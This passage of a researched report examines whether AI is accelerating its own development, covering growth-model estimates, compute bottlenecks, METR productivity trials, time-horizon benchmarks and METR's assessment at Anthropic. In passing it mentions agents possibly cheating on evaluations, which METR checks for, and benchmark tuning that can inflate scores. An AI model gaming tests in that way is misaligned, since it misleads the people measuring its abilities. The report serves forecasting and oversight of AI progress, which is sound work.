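More recent estimates include two from 2025, one by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden and one by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects them and adds one for the efficiency of running AI models. The table includes SAT solvers, which are programs that check whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under fixed constraints. The ranges have different confidence levels, so their widths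 are only roughly comparable.

| Estimate | Type of software | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Learning from fewer trials | | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | | 0.25 to 3.10 |
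| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

In another 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4. Most of the ranges in the table include 1, so they are consistent with either an acceleration or a slowdown.

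Much of the uncertainty comes from deciding what counts as research effort. For chess, Erdil and colleagues point out that it could include only the people working on the leading engines or everyone working on game-playing programs. The smaller group usually grows faster in percentage terms while a field is young, which makes r look lower. In many cases, no measure of effort predicted progress better than assuming that effort made no difference.

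An estimate of r means little unless readers know how research effort was measured. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI models doubles about 1.33 times a year, while staff numbers at the leading companies double about 1.24 times. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 1.07. Including the computing power used for experiments in the measure of effort lowers r to 0.8. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, and using that rate instead of the leading companies' rate would raise r to more than 4.

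The numerator is uncertain too. One of the four estimates of efficiency growth that Tadepalli averages is about a tenth the size of the others. It comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older language-model designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, made up of a factor of about 2,700 from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training and a factor of only 2.6 from changes whose benefit doesn't. If the smaller factor were the right measure, r would be about 0.1.

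This is a serious problem for the idea of a software explosion on a fixed number of chips. In an extreme case Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms help only until they outgrow the computing power available for training, and AI then stops improving until someone builds more chips. An r of 0.1 is probably too pessimistic, though, because companies already own computers large enough for many improvements that would be useless on small ones.

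### Compute as a bottleneck

The derivation treats researchers as the only input, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to researchers when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, perhaps by designing smaller or better experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits what the other can contribute.

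The table shows how much total research effort rises as the number of researchers grows and compute stays fixed, assuming researchers and compute start with equal weight.

| Researchers | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

When σ is 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers would only double total effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires r to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the researchers' share of research spending must exceed 1, so r has to be more than 3 when compute takes two-thirds of the budget. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires b to be negative, which means that ideas get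 easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative b fairly implausible because human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI.

They estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, during which compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably substitutes. This comparison gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

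However, AI models also grew enormously during those years, and researchers may need large experiments to learn about large models. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its biggest models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The estimate of σ changed to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which researchers and experiments would be perfect complements.

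So data from the same companies and years support either a possible explosion or a strict bottleneck. The idea behind the second version is plausible, but its data are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate from Epoch AI, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

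Both versions are based on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also provide little evidence about what would happen if the number of researchers rose a thousandfold, since none of the companies came close to that increase.

AI might also ease the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale can predict how a method will work at full scale, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu include the ratio of test size to full size in their model but hold it constant. If AI systems kept getting better at such predictions, a takeoff could continue even if researchers and full-scale experiments were perfect complements.

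Researchers would learn more from direct experiments than from another analysis of old company accounts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, though this would be expensive. It would be much cheaper to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### The tasks that AI can't do

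People could also be a bottleneck. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the standard version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, production consists of many tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them. As machines get cheaper, the remaining human tasks make up a growing share of total cost, so slow progress on those tasks limits overall growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect. A lasting growth explosion then generally requires automating every task, because no task in the model can be skipped or easily replaced by more of another.

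Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti return to the idea in a 2026 paper subtitled *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*. A weak link is a task that holds back the whole process, as a slow approval step does in an otherwise automated laboratory. Weak links slow growth more when more tasks stay hard to automate and when the rest of the work depends more heavily on them.

Davidson's 2023 model, which produced the three-year takeoff described at the start of this report, also treats tasks as complements, with an elasticity of 0.67. But the speed of takeoff in the model depends mostly on the assumed gap between the computing power and software needed to automate the first 20% of jobs and those needed to automate all jobs. If the gap is small, growing investment and AI's contributions to research close it quickly.

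Tadepalli combines the task model with the equation for software progress. On its own, the equation treats researchers as interchangeable, so it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two ways AI can improve. Its capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all, and its efficiency is how much work it gets out of each chip on those tasks.

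An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the chips do more and more work on the same tasks, while people remain the bottleneck on the rest. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed number of AI workers over more and more tasks, so each task gets fewer of them.

Full automation is not necessary in this model, because the human share of the work can keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. With unlimited AI labour on all other tasks, the most that research effort can rise is:

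maximum increase = 1 / (human-only share)^(1/(1−σ))

σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. If AI does 90% of the tasks and σ is 0, effort can rise at most tenfold, the same limit as in Thorstad's example of a process with one slow step. The maximum is a hundredfold at σ = 0.5 and about 370-fold at 0.61, Tadepalli's main value. The limit therefore depends heavily on σ, but nobody has measured σ for research tasks, and 0.61 comes from a model of the whole economy.

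Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast the human share is shrinking, assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than the horizon and none longer. A statistical fit to the lengths of METR's test tasks implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The resulting returns on capability are 3.45, far above the required 1, while the returns on efficiency are only 1.07.

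The capability figure is uncertain. The fit uses just 15 tasks that take people more than four hours, and none takes longer than 18.5 hours, yet research projects often last months. Including tasks as short as one hour lowers the share automated by each doubling from 60% to 30%. That would reduce the returns on capability to about 1.4, which is still enough. The test tasks also have automatic scoring and clearly defined goals, while much research has neither.

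Tadepalli then drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

The 49% figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs and, as Tadepalli stresses, is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu's bottleneck can't appear in it. It also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing research directions, except as a gain in efficiency. These two omissions bias the result in opposite directions.

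The simulations show that the most helpful measurement would be the rate of efficiency growth. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

### Multiplying the steps of the loop

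Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these assumptions by treating the loop as a chain of measurable steps. More research effort raises software efficiency, higher efficiency produces more capable AI, and more capable AI adds to research effort. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of these steps, and progress accelerates without outside help if that product is above 1.

One analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the analysis takes the strength of the first step, from effort to efficiency, to be 1. For the second step, from efficiency to capability, it estimates that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop is therefore strong enough if each additional point raises total research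 effort by roughly 15%.

The result depends on that last number, for which there is hardly any direct evidence. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose effect on productivity in early 2025 was unclear and possibly zero. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration. The true figure is probably lower, because the engineers may have overestimated their gains and because engineering is only part of research.

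But an average over 16 points can hide a rising trend. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the gain would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, so their estimate is better evidence about 2025 and early 2026 than about later years.

The loop could also exceed the threshold and then weaken, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training an AI system consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process needed no computing power at all, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and some of those can go only so far. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can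 at most double in speed.

For similar reasons, AI could get rapidly better at optimizing algorithms without getting much better at other valuable work. Software efficiency would then accelerate while economic output did not.

Money adds further loops, because more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to make the next AI more capable. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek developed the general theory of such connected loops in 2026. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues use, the strengths of the loops add up, so a software loop of 0.6 and an economic loop of 0.5 are together enough for acceleration. Adding the economic loop makes a takeoff easier to start but probably slower, because companies have to sell their products and build data centres before the money has any effect.

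### How long each round takes

In all these models, improvements feed back continuously. Ord found that if improvement instead comes in separate rounds with a minimum length, growth can't reach infinity in finite time. This may be true even if the rounds keep getting shorter. If round n takes 1/n as long as the first, the total time is infinite, however large the gains. If the rounds shorten slightly faster than that, growth can reach infinity in finite time even with small and shrinking gains, as long as the gains add up without limit.

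Ord thinks that rounds will probably reach some minimum length. If so, progress during a takeoff might be exponential at first, while people do the research, and then accelerate as AI shortens each round. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress would settle into a much faster exponential, and it would finally level off as the possible improvements run out.

This can still be a very hard takeoff. Suppose that each round improves AI by 10%, that the first takes 26 weeks, and that each later round takes 10% less time than the one before until rounds reach a minimum of one week. The first 31 rounds take almost five years and improve AI 19-fold. After that, AI improves about 142-fold every year, though there is no singularity in the mathematical sense.

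Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out a singularity. An estimate of r above 1 is weak evidence of whether an acceleration would last for two doublings or twenty.

Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about speed in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, using a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It is the strength of the feedback from AI to research divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Small gains multiply when the number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1, as in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month development cycle, the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most half every six months, however much money or computing power a company adds. Only a shorter cycle or stronger feedback would raise that limit.

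The strength of the feedback depends partly on how many AI-made improvements pass testing and end up in the next system. An AI could produce excellent ideas but contribute little if the company has no capacity to check them. The process can still be self-amplifying with people involved at every stage, if they check and adopt its results efficiently.

In Burtsev's model, research gets steadily harder as a field approaches the limit of its current methods. If the reproduction number starts at 1.5 and the feedback stays equally strong, the number falls to 1 a third of the way to that limit. A new method could move the limit further away and restart the process, so the takeoff could continue after one burst of progress ends.

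Fast progress is poor evidence that the reproduction number is above 1, because a company can also move fast by hiring people and buying chips. A self-amplifying process can also start so slowly that it looks like ordinary progress, and measuring one company at a time can miss it. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements through published papers, shared software and people who change jobs. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but their combined number is 1.1. A takeoff could then begin across the industry without any single project pulling ahead, as Hanson expected, and a rule that applied only to the leading company might not stop it.

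## What tests and experiments show about AI doing AI research

The growth models depend on how much AI adds to research effort, and a randomised trial seems the obvious way to measure that. METR ran one in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source programmers brought 246 tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to save them time, but tasks took 19% longer with it, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026). *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post about the trial, reports that they thought AI was speeding them up. The AI tools they used are long out of date, but their misjudgement is still a good reason to be wary of people's estimates of their own gains from AI.

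### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

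METR considers even these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

A few such omissions can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. All ten take 20 hours with AI and 38 without, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

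METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the selection bias worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any single task had taken. The first trial may have had a milder form of the selection bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back important tasks and large open-ended ones, where AI might have helped more.

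*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis of the second trial, found speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the context. Its overall estimate was 20%, but only with values deliberately chosen to favour AI. METR thinks the true effect was probably larger than its raw data suggest, though its *Progress Report* (2026) says the whole method is now unreliable.

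The trials cover only ordinary programming, so even a precise result wouldn't show how much AI speeds up research as a whole. They leave out choosing what to study, interpreting results and waiting for experiments to finish. If AI halves the time a researcher spends writing code, and coding takes up a third of the week, the researcher saves a sixth of the week.

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by letting everyone use AI and varying the model. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, so they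 worked about 1.8 times as fast.

This comparison bears directly on whether better AI is better at improving AI. But it covers only one task, with a clear numerical target, and can't show how much either model helped compared with no AI. It also measures active human work, so it is little help in estimating how much sooner a project would finish if people had to wait for computers.

### How long a task AI can finish alone

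METR also tests AI systems working by themselves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the time humans need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

To find it, METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For times of two hours and eight hours, for example, that is four hours. METR then runs the AI system six times on each task, checks for cheating and fits a curve that can be written like this:

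chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points give a k of about 0.58, so on this curve the model would still complete about 30% of tasks that take people twenty hours.

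METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures task difficulty, and that agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. People often misread it as the time an AI can work unattended, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that the calculation ignores the AI's own working time. A time horizon is therefore evidence about whether AI can match human researchers, but not about how quickly one round of improvement could follow another.

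Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these rounded readings:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In March 2025 METR estimated that horizons were doubling about every seven months. The last two rows imply a doubling time of about three months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the true figure was 5 hours, horizons had been doubling about every eight months since GPT-5, and if it was 66 hours, about every six weeks. Lee concludes that nobody can tell from this whether progress sped up.

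The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and the strongest models complete nearly all of its tasks. In January METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but within weeks it described the larger set as nearly saturated. Since adding Claude Mythos Preview in May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

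The trend in time horizons is much more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A consistent error in the human times could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but it would not change the doubling time because it would shift every horizon by the same factor.

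METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. Including those attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If it did, the longest tasks would look too short, and AI would have improved faster than the chart suggests.

### Making training code faster

Some tests are much closer to AI research. METR released RE-Bench in November 2024 to compare people and AI agents on machine learning research engineering. *Investigación*, METR's Spanish-language research list, mentions 71 attempts by human experts, alongside results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. In METR's earlier tests, agents did well on small budgets but fell behind people as budgets grew. Both models are now far out of date, so RE-Bench is mainly useful as a starting point.

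Anthropic has repeatedly tested its models on making a piece of AI training code run faster. The speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. This is strong evidence that newer models are better at one real part of AI development, but it doesn't mean that research goes 52 times faster. Code that can run 52 times faster was very inefficient to begin with, and the code that companies use for their most expensive training runs presumably has much less room for improvement.

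METR compared AI agents with people using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which most of the easy improvements have already been made. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used the contest to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget.

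METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models then started from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | No real gain, as the apparent ones were random noise |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% faster |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% faster |
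| People, for $10,000 at METR's estimated cost | About 4% faster |
| Range of expenditure horizons | $0 to $3,300 |

The human figure is very uncertain because it comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each step. The speedrun's maintainer thought the project could in principle use about 70% of the agents' ideas, but that many were not very original.

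The 52-fold gain and the 1.5% gain came from similar kinds of work, and they probably differ mostly because earlier engineers had left more to find in the first case. This supports Thorstad's point that easy discoveries come first. A takeoff driven by software needs agents that keep finding improvements after the easy ones are gone, and the NanoGPT agents did so only slightly. However, METR's test covered only six models at one point in time. The two oldest achieved nothing, two of the newer ones made real progress, and Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra were not tested.

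METR's expenditure horizon also includes the cost of computing, which the developer trials and time horizons leave out. But an experiment on the speedrun takes less than two minutes, and an agent can then try another idea right away. The tests on small training programs therefore provide little evidence on Whitfill and Wu's question of whether scarce computing power would hold back a takeoff.

### Work that a computer can't score

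All the tests of agents so far rely on results that a computer can check. With such checks, AI can complete very long tasks. In April 2026, METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which agents completed coding work that would take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. But an agent copying an existing program doesn't have to decide what it should do.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the differences between METR's tasks and real work make time horizons almost worthless as a guide to whether AI could replace knowledge workers. METR itself had listed these differences: a computer scores the answers, nobody has to cooperate or compete with anyone else, and few tasks punish mistakes. On the messiest half of the tasks in the original study, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time.

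The gap Witkin describes has lasted, but he goes too far, since a test can leave out much of a job and still track real progress on the rest. His 30% figure also concerns models from early 2025 or before. In March 2026, METR asked the maintainers of software projects to judge code that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. METR's *Notes* reports that they would have rejected about half of it. Records of real work inside AI companies also show much shorter tasks than the benchmarks do, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours.

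METR responded with a new set of tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

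METR's staff design evaluations as part of their own research, so they are well placed to judge the results. But their tastes may be demanding or idiosyncratic, and philosophy is fairly different from machine learning. Still, a model that can't tell a useful evaluation from a useless one would be poorly suited to running a research programme.

If people still have to choose the questions and judge the answers, that work becomes the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described. A hard takeoff would require AI to take over this judgement as well. Developers have found judgement harder to train, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, works best when a computer can recognise success immediately. It may take months to find out whether a new research direction works.

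## Whether AI progress is already accelerating

AI could speed up research long before it can choose the questions or judge the answers, because people can do those parts while machines do the rest. If this has already begun, AI models should be improving faster than they used to. Researchers have looked for this acceleration in public benchmark scores and in AI companies' own records. Most of this evidence suggests that progress has accelerated, but how much it has accelerated and how much of that is due to AI are much less certain.

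### Public benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a speed-up in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola. A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so they judged each curve by how well it predicted new data. They fitted each curve to the scores up to a certain date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

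Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. The best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to all other models. Reasoning models, which companies began releasing in 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. They began with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that keep bending upward also predicted the scores well, so the data can't show whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating. Only continuing acceleration would suggest a feedback loop.

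Progress on WeirdML fit a single straight line best, so it showed no clear acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that this is because companies have not trained their models for WeirdML's restrictive conditions. But the study could have missed a change, because it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The three measures on which progress did accelerate consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers and companies have worked hardest to improve.

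A new training method can cause a speed-up like this even if people do all the research. At first, companies used little of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase the amount used for it much faster than the total. Suppose total computing power triples every year, and the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10% and then to 50%. Computing power for reinforcement learning then grows 30-fold in the first year and 15-fold in the second. After that, its share can at most double, so its growth has to fall back toward threefold a year.

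*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from 2026, uses this argument to explain why time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of computing budgets. Such a slowdown would be evidence that the new method caused most of the speed-up, because a feedback loop would not fade for that reason.

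One unusually large model can also make a trend look steeper. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the jump in scores with Claude Mythos Preview. Leaked information suggested the model belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If Anthropic simply used more computing power than usual, later models might return to a slower pace. Anthropic may also tune its models to its internal benchmarks, which would make its own scores higher than Epoch AI's independent ones.

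Revenue is harder than a benchmark score to inflate by tuning a model to a test. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so growth in the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. If OpenAI started with 90% of the revenue and grew 3.5-fold every year, while Anthropic started with 10% and grew tenfold, their combined revenue would grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stayed constant. Likewise, the best benchmark score can accelerate when a faster-improving company overtakes the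 leader.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public scores leave out unreleased models and reveal little about why progress has sped up. METR got access to much better data when its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

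The blogger thezvi quotes METR's account of its access in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw benchmark scores for internal models, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, figures for training compute and headcount, employee surveys, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data.

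METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Steady progress on such an index appears as a roughly straight line, so METR compared the slope before October 2025 with the slope since then.

| Estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
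| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI scores with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's own estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |

A multiple of 1.9 means that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 published with Haiku 5.5 because METR included unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which finished training between July and October. According to thezvi, these models rule out a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, which someone could argue from the released models alone.

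The 1.9 estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling of the pace. METR also gave two possible reasons why the multiple falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam attributes much of Anthropic's speed-up to catching up with the leaders. A company can do that partly by adopting methods its rivals have already found, so its pace may drop once it reaches the front.

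METR warned, according to Infobae, that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like acceleration. AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at research.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but is substantially uncertain about this. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

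The 80% refers only to the increase in pace. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI contributes 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without that contribution the pace would be 1.2 times the old one. Progress is therefore about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. For the other multiples that METR considers plausible, 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.1. These figures exclude any speedup AI already provided before October 2025.

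Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This need not contradict METR's finding about training compute, because companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments. But it makes the 80% figure less certain. METR can calculate the change in pace from benchmark scores, but working out how much each cause contributed requires a judgement about what would have happened without AI.

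Even a doubling of the pace of progress would not show that an intelligence explosion had begun. If AI doubled the pace and it then stayed constant, ten years of progress at the old pace would take five. In an intelligence explosion, the pace would keep rising, which in the simplest growth models requires r to be above 1. One year of data is too little to distinguish a lasting one-time increase from the start of a continuing rise.

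METR nevertheless sees a significant risk of further acceleration. In the findings that thezvi quotes, it reports no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This finding, from people who had seen internal records, counts somewhat against the strict bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and it says it is not confident in its current view.

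Outsiders can't check this part of the assessment. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

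Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had a financial interest in how people saw its progress. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose when they depended on hidden evidence. It acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements. According to thezvi, the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which is mildly reassuring. A reader who disregards the hidden evidence still has the benchmark estimate, but has little basis for accepting the 80% figure or the conclusion about bottlenecks.

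### Twelve times the productivity, twice the progress

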